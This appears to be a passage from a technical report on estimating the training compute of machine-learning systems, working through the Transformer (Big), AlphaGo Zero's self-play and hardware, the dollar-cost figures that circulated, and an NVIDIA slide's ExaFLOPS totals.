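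The errors from these mistakes multiply. Suppose a team trained a network on V100s in single precision and reached 40 per cent of the peak, or 6.3 TFLOP/s per chip. An outsider who used the tensor-core peak and forgot about utilization would assume 125 TFLOP/s per chip and get an estimate 20 times too high, even with the correct chip model, number of chips and training time.

### Four figures for one Transformer

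The Transformer (Big) is a good test of how far careful estimates agree, because four groups have published a compute figure for it and its training is well documented. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, reports that training took 3.5 days on eight P100s. It also reports 300,000 updates at 1.0 second each, which comes to just under 3.5 days, so the training time is reliable.

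| Source | Method | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | counting operations | 7.0 × 10^18 |
| OpenAI | probably chips and time | 7.7 × 10^18 |
| Patterson and colleagues | chips, time and measured speed | 1.6 × 10^19 |
| Vaswani and colleagues | chips, time and assumed speed | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The highest figure is 3.3 times the lowest. Most of the disagreement among the hardware estimates is about how fast a P100 really ran. Vaswani and colleagues assumed a "sustained" 9.5 TFLOP/s:

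8 × 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 302,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

The figure of 9.5 teraflops is slightly above the peak of one version of the P100 and 90 per cent of the peak of the other. Few training runs come close to peak. Patterson and colleagues measured 6.7, so the original figure is about 1.4 times the measured one. It was good enough for its purpose of comparing the Transformer with earlier translation systems, all estimated in the same way.

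OpenAI didn't publish how it calculated its figure, which is a third of the one in the original paper. It probably took the 9.5 TFLOP/s as a peak and applied its usual utilization, which gives 3.2 TFLOP/s, less than half the speed Patterson and colleagues measured. That utilization was too low because the Transformer suits GPUs unusually well. Vaswani and colleagues designed it so that the chips could process all the words of a sentence at once during training, whereas earlier translation networks had to process them in order.

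Epoch AI's figure is also too low because it undercounts the input to the Transformer's attention step, which works in 16 parallel parts called heads. In the formulas by Vaswani and colleagues, each head takes as input all 1,024 values that represent a token, but Epoch AI's calculation uses only 64. Correcting this alone raises the compute for each attention layer from 2.6 million to 8.5 million FLOP per token, and the total from 7.0 × 10^18 to 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The rule of six, with the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

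That still leaves a gap between 9.3 × 10^18 and the 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP of Patterson and colleagues. Their speeds come from a Google profiler that counts the operations a chip performs, so their total is also an operation count, but one made by software. Part of the gap may be due to the batch size. Vaswani and colleagues describe batches of approximately 25,000 tokens in each language, which Epoch AI used, while Patterson and colleagues put the batch at 32,768. The larger number may include padding, the blank tokens added to short sentences to match the length of longer ones in the same batch. The chips do arithmetic on padding too. Counting 32,768 tokens per batch raises the corrected total to 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. The remaining factor of 1.3 is harder to explain, though a count by hand always leaves out some small operations.

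OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures are within about 10 per cent of each other, but mostly by luck. OpenAI probably assumed less than half the real speed, and Epoch AI undercounted the attention layers. The measured total is about twice as high as either figure.

All four figures are within a factor of two of 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, despite an assumed speed close to the peak, a utilization that was too low and a mistake in the operation count. Uncertainty about utilization therefore can't explain a published figure for the same training run that is ten or a hundred times higher.

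## Reconstructing AlphaGo Zero's training, whose hardware was not reported

"Attention Is All You Need" reports which chips trained the Transformer, how many, and for how long, but DeepMind never stated how many machines played the games that AlphaGo Zero learned from. Those games took nearly all of the compute, so anyone working from chips and training time has to guess the most important number. Counting operations works better here, because DeepMind described the network and the games in detail.

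### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a Go position and outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its parameters start out random, so at first it plays randomly. It uses no human games and learns only by playing against itself.

Before each move in a training game, the program looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations. A simulation has three steps:

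1. The program starts from the current position and follows moves it has already explored. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far and that it hasn't tried often.
2. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network once to rate the possible next moves and estimate the winner.
3. It uses this estimate to update the average result of every move that led there.

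Then it plays a move. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks at random, giving more weight to moves it tried in more simulations. After that, it plays the move it tried most.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices. It also brings the network's predictions of the winner closer to the actual results of the games. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. Search still matters a great deal at the end of training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the *Nature* paper that introduced the program, rates the finished network at 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. On this scale, a player who is 200 points stronger wins three games out of four.

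For the compute estimate, the important point is that playing takes only forward passes, but about 1,600 of them for every move.

### What DeepMind reported

DeepMind trained the program twice, both times from random parameters. The first run took about 3 days and produced 4.9 million games. The second used a network about twice as deep, took about 40 days and produced 29 million games. DeepMind updated the smaller network 700,000 times and the larger one 3.1 million times, with 2,048 positions per update. It used 64 GPUs and 19 CPUs for the updates. A move in self-play took about 0.4 seconds.

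Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues don't report how many machines played the training games or what chips those machines had. They mention four TPUs, but the finished program used those to play matches. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* by Silver and Hassabis (2017), doesn't give the training hardware either. A University of Alberta course page on game-playing programs includes the number and type of machines that trained AlphaGo Zero in a list headed *what we don't know*.

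The average game length is also missing. Counting operations requires this length but not the number of machines, and the length is much easier to guess.

### The work in one evaluation

The network resembles ResNet, but its input is a board of 19 by 19 points instead of a photograph. Almost every layer has 256 filters, each covering 3 by 3 points with 256 values per point, and applies them at all 361 points. By the usual formula for a convolutional layer, this takes

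2 × 3² × 256 × 256 × 361 ≈ 4.26 × 10^8 FLOP.

The larger network has 39 blocks with two of these layers each, or 78 layers:

78 × 4.26 × 10^8 ≈ 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP per evaluation

The first layer comes before the blocks and takes 17 values per point, so it adds less than a thousandth to the total, and the output layers add even less. The smaller network has 19 blocks and takes 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP.

DeepMind describes the networks as having 20 and 40 blocks, apparently counting the first layer as a block. Taking "40" literally gives 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP, which is 3 per cent too high, but the error makes no practical difference.

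### Counting both runs

Assuming that games lasted 200 moves on average, self-play in the 40-day run took

3.3 × 10^10 × 1,600 simulations × 200 moves × 29 million games ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Self-play has a factor of one, so multiplying by the usual three would wrongly give 9 × 10^23.

Two other jobs, updating the network and testing it, ran alongside self-play. Updating does need the factor of three. After every 1,000 updates, the new version played 400 test games against the best version so far, and DeepMind adopted it for self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. The test games also used 1,600 simulations per move. The table gives the compute for each job in FLOP, again assuming 200 moves per game.

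| | 3-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Test games | 280,000 | 1.24 million |
| FLOP per evaluation | 1.6 × 10^10 | 3.3 × 10^10 |
| Compute for self-play | 2.5 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Compute for test games | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Compute for updates | 7.0 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^20 |

The 40-day run took about 12 times as much compute as the 3-day run, because it had about six times as many games and each evaluation took twice as much arithmetic. The two runs are easy to confuse because both programs are called AlphaGo Zero. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The 40-day run produced the program rated 5,185. Attributing the 40-day run's compute to the 3-day program overstates that program's compute by a factor of about 12.

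DeepMind also used the network from the 3-day run to tune the search settings for the 40-day run, so at least some of the shorter run's compute counts as development compute for the larger system.

### Why the 64 GPUs are the wrong hardware

Updating the network took about 0.2 per cent of the compute in the 40-day run. Producing one position for the network to learn from takes about 1,600 forward passes, while learning from it once takes as much arithmetic as three. The network learned from 6.3 billion positions, and the games contained about 5.8 billion, so it used each position about once on average. The ratio of compute for updating to compute for play is therefore close to 3 to 1,600. It doesn't depend on the size of the network, which affects both equally.

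Even the test games took about 20 times as much compute as the updates.

But the 64 GPUs that did the updates are the only training hardware Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list, so it is tempting to put them into the hardware formula. They don't name the model. With Epoch AI's average of 5.8 TFLOP/s for a 2017 chip and a utilization of a third, the result is

64 × 5.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 3.46 million seconds × 0.33 ≈ 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

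This is a decent estimate of the compute for the updates, which was 6.3 × 10^20 by the operation count, but it is more than 700 times too low for the whole training run. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because the number of chips, the speed and the time are all reasonable.

Go programmers noticed early on that self-play took up most of the computation. In *Zero performance*, a thread on the Computer-go mailing list, one participant worked out how long it would take to repeat the experiment. The estimate treated the time for updates as zero, both because self-play dominated and because the updates could run in parallel. Another participant had mentioned a speed of about 10 seconds per move. At that speed, a single machine would need about 1,800 years to play 29 million games of 200 moves.

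### How many chips played the games

A single machine can't have played all the games. Dan Huang's *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) points out that at 0.4 seconds per move, one machine could make only 648,000 moves in three days, enough for about 3,000 games. Huang then used the speed to infer the number of machines, assuming 211 moves per game:

4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 1,595 machines

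Huang also assumed that each machine had four TPUs, like the one that played the matches, which gave 6,380 TPUs. For the 40-day run, the same method gives about 1,420 machines if a move took 0.8 seconds with the deeper network. The two machine counts are close, as expected if DeepMind used much the same machines for both runs.

McAllester (2020) did a similar calculation for the 3-day run in *AlphaZero Results*, a set of lecture slides. McAllester estimated the total thinking time at about 8 years and concluded that about 1,000 searches ran in parallel. This estimate differs from Huang's only in the length of the games. At 0.4 seconds per move, 8 years of thinking comes to about 130 moves per game, compared with Huang's 211.

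AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, provides a better check because DeepMind reported its hardware. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports 5,000 first-generation TPUs for self-play and 64 second-generation TPUs for the updates. The first-generation TPU was an inference chip, but it could run self-play because that needs only forward passes. In Go, AlphaZero played 21 million games in 34 hours, with 800 simulations and 0.2 seconds per move. That is 4,000 simulations per second, the same as in AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

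Given these numbers, Huang's figure of four TPUs per machine is probably wrong. If each of the 5,000 TPUs worked on its own game, they made about 3.1 billion moves in 34 hours, or 146 per game. If four TPUs shared each game, the average would be only 36 moves, far too few for Go on a full-size board. The chess speeds also suggest one TPU per game. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations in 0.04 seconds, or 20,000 per second, a quarter of the 80,000 positions per second it searched in matches on a four-TPU machine. The ratio is the same for shogi, or Japanese chess, at 10,000 and 40,000.

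AlphaZero's hardware also gives an estimate of AlphaGo Zero's, which doesn't depend on how long the games were if their length was about the same for both programs. AlphaZero's Go training took 170,000 TPU-hours (5,000 chips for 34 hours). Multiplying games by simulations per move shows that AlphaGo Zero did a little less than half as much searching in its 3-day run. If it had the same chips and a network of the same size, that run needed about 79,000 TPU-hours, or 1,100 TPUs for three days. The 40-day run did 12 times as much work, so it needed about 1,000 TPUs. Huang's figure of 6,380 is therefore probably about six times too high, because of the number of TPUs per machine (a factor of four) and the length of the games (the rest).

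One first-generation TPU could just about reach the reported speed. Evaluating 4,000 positions per second with the smaller network takes 65 trillion operations per second, or 71 per cent of the chip's peak. That share is high but plausible, because AlphaGo Zero evaluated positions in groups of eight and applied nearly every parameter at 361 points in each position. It therefore used those parameters 2,888 times per fetch from memory, well above the roughly 1,350 needed to keep the chip busy.

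Comparing training times alone would overstate how much more compute AlphaGo Zero used than AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, which is 120 times the 8 hours AlphaZero took to overtake the program that beat Lee Sedol. Silver, Hubert and colleagues give this ratio as 100. But AlphaZero had about five times as many chips, so AlphaGo Zero's compute was only about 24 times as large.

### A replication with known hardware

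Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) at Facebook rebuilt the method, published their code and games, and reported the hardware they used. In *ELF OpenGo*, they call the total compute used for AlphaGo Zero unknown because DeepMind didn't report how many machines it used for self-play. They suspected that self-play took the most compute.

Their own run supports this. They used 2,000 V100 GPUs for self-play and another 8 V100s for updating the network, so updates took 0.4 per cent of the hardware. More chips for updates would not have helped, because the network would have learned from the same games too often.

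ELF OpenGo's main network was the same size as AlphaGo Zero's smaller one, and it also ran 1,600 simulations per move. Each GPU made roughly one move per second. The operation count for AlphaGo Zero's smaller network implies a speed of

1.6 × 10^10 FLOP × 1,600 ≈ 26 × 10^12 FLOP/s

on each V100. OpenAI's V100s averaged 24.6 TFLOP/s when training GPT-3, so this is a believable speed for the chip when it works with 16-bit numbers, as it did here. If the count of operations per move were wrong by a factor of ten, the implied speed would be either above the chip's peak or suspiciously low.

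Tian and colleagues give two training times, 9 days and 16 days. The longer one fits their other numbers better. In 16 days, 2,000 GPUs each making one move per second would make 2.8 billion moves. Over 20 million games, that is 138 moves per game, close to AlphaZero's 146. With 9 days, the average would be 78, which seems too short. If training took 16 days, self-play used about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. ELF OpenGo played four times as many games as AlphaGo Zero did in its 3-day run, so if the games were equally long, it used about four times as much compute for self-play.

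### OpenAI's and Epoch AI's values

OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, as Carey read it off the chart, is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's 3.4 × 10^23. Both must be for the 40-day run, since the 3-day run took less than 3 × 10^22 even assuming long games. The simple count of 3.1 × 10^23 is a little below Epoch AI's figure.

The simple count is probably too high because many games ended early. AlphaGo Zero resigned when its chances of winning fell below a threshold, except in 10 per cent of games, which were played to the end to check that it wasn't resigning too soon. Tian and colleagues found that resigning saved a lot of computation. The results for AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo suggest an average of about 140 or 150 moves per game rather than 200. At 146 moves per game, self-play in the 40-day run comes to 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

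Reusing earlier searches may have saved more computation. After each move, AlphaGo Zero kept the part of its search that started from the new position. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues don't make clear whether the 1,600 simulations for the next move included those it had kept. If they did, and kept simulations made up 30 per cent of the 1,600 on average, the program needed only 1,120 new evaluations per move, and the total falls to 1.6 × 10^23. This matches OpenAI's figure, but the 30 per cent is only an illustration. The program in the 40-day run also had a table of positions it had already evaluated, so it could avoid evaluating a position again when a different order of moves led to it.

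The *Nature* paper suggests that the savings were real. It reports the same 0.4 seconds per search for test games in the 40-day run, although the larger network takes twice as long per evaluation. A single first-generation TPU at peak speed could do only about 1,100 evaluations in that time. Either each search ran on more than one chip, or about a third of the 1,600 simulations needed no new evaluation.

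There are smaller errors in the other direction. The test games add about 4 per cent, and any games that the machines abandoned would be missing from the 29 million. In an ELF OpenGo mode modelled on AlphaGo Zero, the machines dropped unfinished games whenever a new network replaced the old one. DeepMind didn't report whether its machines did this.

The number format is another possible reason for the gap. If DeepMind used first-generation TPUs for AlphaGo Zero, as it did for AlphaZero, most of the operations were on 8-bit whole numbers and weren't strictly FLOP. Both OpenAI and Epoch AI evidently counted them anyway, since leaving them out would omit almost the entire run. The first TPU's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is twice the second's with 16-bit numbers, so an estimate from hardware that assumes the wrong chip is off by a factor of two. OpenAI didn't publish its calculation for AlphaGo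 Zero, so it's impossible to tell whether its lower figure comes from shorter games, fewer evaluations or a different assumption about the chips.

The best single estimate for the 40-day run is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is probably somewhat high, because it exceeds even the simple count that assumes 200 moves per game. Both published figures are within a factor of two of this estimate, even though nobody outside DeepMind knows how many machines played the games.

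## Separating the hardware that runs a system from the hardware that trains it

DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs to play matches. Several news outlets wrote that these chips had trained the program, which understates the training hardware by a factor of about 250. Other writers said the four chips cost $25 million, which was probably the price of the training hardware and is at least 150 times too high for the machine that played the matches. A rough estimate of inference compute is enough to catch both mistakes.

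### Operations per use

A finished system needs a speed of

operations per use × uses per second,

where a use is one task, such as labelling a photograph or choosing a move. The result is in FLOP/s, so an estimator can compare it with the speed of the machine. If it is above the machine's peak, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

ResNet needs 2.3 × 10^10 FLOP to label a photograph, so the first TPU, with a peak of 92 trillion operations per second, could label at most about 4,000 photographs a second. At 21.4 trillion, the average speed Google got on its own networks, the chip could label about 940 a second. At that rate, a single chip would take less than six days to use as much compute as training ResNet did.

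The compute for a Go move depends mostly on how long the program searches. The table uses AlphaGo Zero's larger network, which takes 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP per evaluation.

| Use | FLOP |
|---|---|
| AlexNet labels a photograph | 1.5 × 10^9 |
| ResNet labels a photograph | 2.3 × 10^10 |
| AlphaGo Zero picks a move without searching | 3.3 × 10^10 |
| AlphaGo Zero picks a move in self-play (1,600 simulations) | 5.3 × 10^13 |
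| AlphaGo Zero picks a move in a tournament (5 seconds on four TPUs) | at most 0.9 to 1.8 × 10^15 |

Silver and colleagues don't report how many positions the program evaluated in five seconds, so the last row gives the most that four TPUs could do. The lower value is for second-generation TPUs and the higher one for the first generation. It isn't clear which kind the machine had. The Verge's *AI, the humanity!* reported in May 2017 that AlphaGo Master, the version before AlphaGo Zero, ran on a second-generation machine. But Silver and colleagues cite the paper by Jouppi and colleagues on the first generation when they mention the four TPUs.

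Without searching, AlphaGo Zero needs only about one and a half times as much compute per move as ResNet needs per photograph. Playing this way, it was still rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version, which had five seconds per move on 176 GPUs.

In formal matches, each player had two hours per game. AlphaGo Zero's four TPUs could perform at most 1.3 to 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP in that time, while its 40-day training run used about 2 × 10^23. AlphaGo Zero would have had to play at least 75,000 match games to match its training compute.

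Comparing the required speed with the machine's peak can show which chip a system used. According to Current Analysis' *The Chess Dominance of Google's AlphaZero Teaches Us More About Chips* (2017), AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second on four TPUs. If its network had the same 38 main layers as AlphaGo Zero's smaller network, applied to 64 squares instead of 361 points, one evaluation takes 2.9 × 10^9 FLOP, and 80,000 evaluations per second require 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. This is 62 per cent of the peak speed of four first-generation TPUs, but 125 per cent of the peak of four second-generation ones. If each position needed its own evaluation, AlphaZero must have played on the older chip.

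### The hardware DeepMind listed

Silver and colleagues give the playing hardware for four versions of AlphaGo. The ratings come from their tournament with five seconds per move.

| Version | Best-known result | Playing hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs on many machines | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs on many machines | 3,739 |
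| AlphaGo Master | won 60 online games against top professionals, January 2017 | 4 TPUs on one machine | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11 | 4 TPUs on one machine | 5,185 |

The list covers only the chips that ran the neural networks. AlphaGo Fan also used 1,202 CPUs, according to Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol*. The article's title names Lee Sedol, but the figure comes from DeepMind's paper on the version that beat Fan Hui. AlphaGo Fan used the CPUs to play fast random games to the end, which helped it judge positions. AlphaGo Zero doesn't do this.

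Master played on four TPUs and AlphaGo Lee on 48, so Master was much more efficient at playing. David Silver, who led the project, told an audience in China in May 2017 that Master needed a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation, which is close to the ratio of the chip counts. Andy Okun, who reported the talk, wrote that Master ran on one TPU rather than four, but Silver may have been counting boards instead of chips. The website gotcha! reposted a report that AlphaGo could play a match on one of Google's new TPU boards, each of which held four chips.

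Silver also told The Verge that people shouldn't think of AlphaGo as needing computing power beyond the reach of normal people. He was right about playing, but training the program cost far more than most people could afford. Google began renting out boards of four TPUs in February 2018 for $6.50 an hour, so a four-hour match would have cost $26.

### Four TPUs in the news

DeepMind's wording made the mistake easy. In the main text of the *Nature* paper, the sentence about the four TPUs follows a description of the match against AlphaGo Lee, so it clearly refers to playing. But in the methods section, the entry for AlphaGo Zero first describes how the program learns from self-play, and then states that it "uses just a single machine in the Google Cloud with 4 TPUs". Silver and Hassabis published a chart of the four versions' hardware and power consumption, with a caption about AlphaGo becoming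 more efficient, but didn't mention that the chart left out training.

Many reporters took the four TPUs to be the training hardware:

- Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017), republished from Quartz, had AlphaGo Zero training on one machine with four TPUs and the previous version training on 48. It concluded that brute computing power had not made the difference.
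- Scientific American's *AI versus AI* also reported that the training involved four TPUs. It quoted Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, calling it remarkable that DeepMind could train the system "in 40 days, on four TPUs".
- Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data* compared the 176 GPUs that AlphaGo Fan ran on with four TPUs "for training", and credited the difference to better algorithms and chips.

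bit-tech got it right, writing that AlphaGo Zero "runs on" four TPUs.

AlphaGo Zero's training probably took about 1,000 TPUs, so four is too few by a factor of about 250. An estimate of training compute from this number could be even further off. Four second-generation TPUs running at a third of their peak for 40 days would perform

4 × 46 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.33 × 3.46 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP,

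which is about a thousand times too low. The extra factor of four comes from the other two assumptions. First-generation chips, which DeepMind more likely used, have twice the peak speed, and they probably ran at about twice the assumed utilization.

Some articles included enough information for readers to spot the mistake. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, citing Agence France-Presse, mentioned the four processing units and the 4.9 million training games in the same sentence. Even if each TPU played its own game, four TPUs could have finished less than 1 per cent of those games in three days.

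Reporters also had a clear counterexample within two months, when DeepMind published AlphaZero's hardware. Current Analysis correctly reported 5,000 TPUs for self-play and four for matches, and a later Scientific American article also said the 5,000 TPUs were used for self-play.

The mistake affected what people concluded from AlphaGo Zero. Etzioni told *Nature*'s news staff that it was "nothing short of amazing" to surpass earlier versions with less training time and computer power. The paper supports the claim about time, since AlphaGo Lee trained for several months and the first AlphaGo Zero for three days. But it doesn't report how many chips trained AlphaGo Lee, so nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether AlphaGo Zero's training had needed less computing power. Silver told reporters that algorithms matter much more than computing or data. That fits how AlphaGo Zero played, since it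 was much stronger than AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth of the chips, but not how it was trained, which took more compute than almost any other system of its time.

### $25 million for four chips

Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reported that the program still needed huge computing power, namely four TPUs, which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, "estimated to be US$25 million of hardware". Taken literally, this means that each chip cost $6.25 million and that AlphaGo Lee's 48 chips, at the same price, cost $300 million.

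Wikipedia then gave about $25 million as the hardware cost of a single AlphaGo Zero system, including the four TPUs. This is more misleading than *Nature*'s sentence, because it clearly refers to one playing machine, while a reader of *Nature* might suspect that something is missing. The figure was also applied to AlphaZero. In *Stockfish vs. Alpha-Zero hardware discrepancy*, on a chess forum, SillyPants71 reported having read that AlphaZero was running on $25 million of hardware and asked what its opponent, the chess program Stockfish, had run on. The price matters a lot in judging whether that match was fair.

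Google didn't sell TPUs, but its rental price gives an upper limit on what they cost. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* calculated that renting a board of four chips for three years, the lifetime it usually assumes for computing hardware, would cost $171,000. Unless Google rented out its boards at a loss, four TPUs cost it less than that. The rental price wasn't especially low, since AI Impacts found it uncompetitive with the cheapest GPUs. Wikipedia's figure is therefore at least 146 times too high.

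Hassabis was probably talking about the training hardware. Spread over about 1,000 TPUs, $25 million comes to $25,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network. If he meant 5,000 TPUs, the number DeepMind used for AlphaZero soon afterwards, it comes to $5,000 per chip. So four chips would have cost between $20,000 and $100,000, which makes Wikipedia's figure 250 to 1,250 times too high.

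The Edge AI and Vision Alliance article *Microsoft's OpenAI Deal Puts Spotlight on Access to High End AI Compute* (2019) gave $25 million as the estimated cost of "AlphaGo Zero hardware", without giving the number of chips. The figure may well be right for the hardware that trained the system, but readers can't tell whether it refers to that or to the hardware that ran it.

### What the other dollar figures measure

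Five more dollar figures for AlphaGo Zero, or for the largest training runs of its time, are in circulation. They measure different things.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Hassabis, in Nature | buying hardware, probably for training |
| up to $35 million | Hassabis, quoted by Carey | buying training hardware that DeepMind also used for other projects |
| $35.4 million | Huang | renting enough TPUs to repeat the 40-day run |
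| about $3 million | Carey | Google's own cost for the 40-day run |
| about $10 million | Carey | Google's own cost for the whole experiment, including earlier trials |
| single-digit millions | OpenAI | buying the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 |

The two $35 million figures agree by coincidence, so they don't confirm each other. Hassabis gave a purchase price for equipment that lasts for years, while Huang calculated the rent for 40 days.

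Huang's figure is also too high because Huang priced each chip at $6.50 an hour, which was Google's price for a board of four, as InfoQ (2018) and AI Impacts reported. SiliconANGLE's *Google's TPU chips for AI are now available on its public cloud* (2018) called the whole board "a single TPU". Correcting the price reduces Huang's $35.4 million to $8.8 million, and the $2.99 million for the 3-day run to about $750,000.

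The number of chips was probably too high as well, by a factor of nearly six. The best estimate of the compute gives a price that doesn't depend on that number. In training the Transformer (Big), Google's second TPU averaged 28.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, one board would need

2 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ (4 × 28.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.7 × 10^9 seconds,

or about 480,000 hours, which would cost $3.1 million at $6.50 an hour. Renting V100 GPUs instead would have cost somewhat more. TOP500's *Google Expands Its GPU Cloud Options* gives a price of $2.48 an hour, and Facebook's replication suggests a speed of about 26 × 10^12 FLOP/s for this kind of work. The total is then $5.3 million. An outsider in 2018 would therefore have paid roughly $3 million to $5 million to repeat the 40-day run, and Huang's figure is about seven to eleven times too high.

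Google's own cost is harder to estimate. Carey's estimate of $3 million is a tenth of Huang's rental figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* also describes a big difference between internal and public prices, but notes that Google had to pay to develop several generations of the chip as well. Applying Carey's method to the corrected rent gives $0.3 million to $0.5 million for the final run.

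Amortization is another way to estimate the training cost. It spreads the purchase price over the life of the hardware and charges the training run only for the time it used. If the hardware lasts three years, a 40-day run uses 3.7 per cent of its life. The run's share of Hassabis's $25 million or $35 million is therefore $0.9 million to $1.3 million, or less if other projects used some of the machines at the same time. This is several hundred thousand dollars more than Carey's method gives with the corrected rent, but both results are well below $3 million.

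Neither method covers the full cost. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimate hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff costs separately for newer models. Energy was only 2 to 6 per cent of the total, but staff was one of the largest items for models such as GPT-4, at tens of millions of dollars. None of the AlphaGo Zero figures includes DeepMind's salaries, as Huang acknowledged.

Carey's estimate of $10 million is probably too high even for compute alone. Carey based it partly on Huang's estimate of the rent, which contains errors, and partly on Hassabis's figure of $35 million for hardware. Subtracting something from the $35 million for other projects and adding costs such as electricity gives $10 million to $30 million, but this assigns most of the purchase price to a single project, as if the machines had been worthless afterwards. Tripling the amortized cost of $1.3 million,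 to allow for trial runs as generously as Carey did, gives about $4 million. DeepMind may have done more trial runs than Carey allowed for, so $10 million isn't impossible.

OpenAI's remark conflicts with Hassabis's figures. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and noted that the amortized cost was much lower. The remark should apply to AlphaGo Zero, which was at the top of OpenAI's chart. But $25 million is at least two and a half times any amount in that range, and $35 million is even further off. Hassabis's two figures also differ from each other, though the higher one was given as a maximum ("as much as"). Carey didn't name the outlet that had reported the higher figure.

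Hassabis may have meant all the TPUs available to DeepMind, which could explain the conflict. If there were about 5,000 of them, the 1,000 or so that trained AlphaGo Zero would have cost $5 million to $7 million. That would fit both OpenAI's remark and the report that other projects shared the hardware. Neither Hassabis nor OpenAI published a breakdown, so this explanation remains a guess.

The cost of reproducing a result today is another separate quantity. According to *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), an interview with Eric Jang, a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars. One reason is that methods have improved. In 2020, the open-source program KataGo had already cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go program by a factor of 40. Multiplying the new price by the operations a dollar bought in 2026 would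 therefore greatly underestimate the compute used in the 2017 run.

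## Telling a total from a rate, and one version of a system from another

A published compute figure can be roughly right and still mislead if its unit has two meanings or several models share one name. An NVIDIA slide has both problems. It appears in *AI for Industry* (2017) under the heading "Neural network complexity is exploding", and Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, showed the same numbers in a talk, *Scaling of Machine Learning* (2018). The table compares the slide with figures from the developers' papers, from OpenAI and from the Transformer paper.

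| System | Compute on the slide | Parameters on the slide | Training compute elsewhere, in FLOP | Parameters elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, image recognition | 7 ExaFLOPS | 60 million | 1.05 × 10^19 | about 60 million |
| Deep Speech 2, speech recognition | 20 ExaFLOPS | 300 million | 2.1 to 2.6 × 10^19 | 38 to 72 million |
| Google's translation system | 100 ExaFLOPS | 8.7 billion | 1.4 × 10^20 to 6.8 × 10^21 | 278 million |

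Exa stands for 10^18. Computer engineers normally use "exaFLOPS" for a speed, but on this slide it means the total number of operations in training.

### Why the slide's figures are totals

The ResNet figure is easy to check from Dally's own talk, which gives 22.6 billion FLOP for running one photograph through the network. With the usual factor of three for training,

7 × 10^18 ÷ (22.6 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 images) ≈ 86 epochs.

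Ninety epochs is a normal length for a training run. NVIDIA's slides mention that number for a smaller ResNet, and training the large one for 90 epochs would take 7.3 × 10^18 FLOP, which rounds to 7 exaFLOP. OpenAI's total is higher because the original developers ran 120 epochs.

Deep Speech 2 came from the Chinese company Baidu. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) states that training one model takes "tens of exaFLOPs", and a footnote defines one exaFLOP as 10^18 operations. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks at Scale* (Ehlsen, 2016), the summary of a talk about Baidu's speech systems, gives a figure of more than 10 "Exaflops" per model.

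OpenAI estimated the total in two ways. From the hardware, it got

16 GPUs × 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 432,000 seconds × 0.50 ≈ 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP.

The 432,000 seconds equal five days, and the 50 per cent utilization matches what Amodei and colleagues reported. For the operation count, OpenAI assumed 20 epochs on 12,000 hours of speech, with 50 time steps per second and 98 million multiply-adds per step. It gave the result as 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

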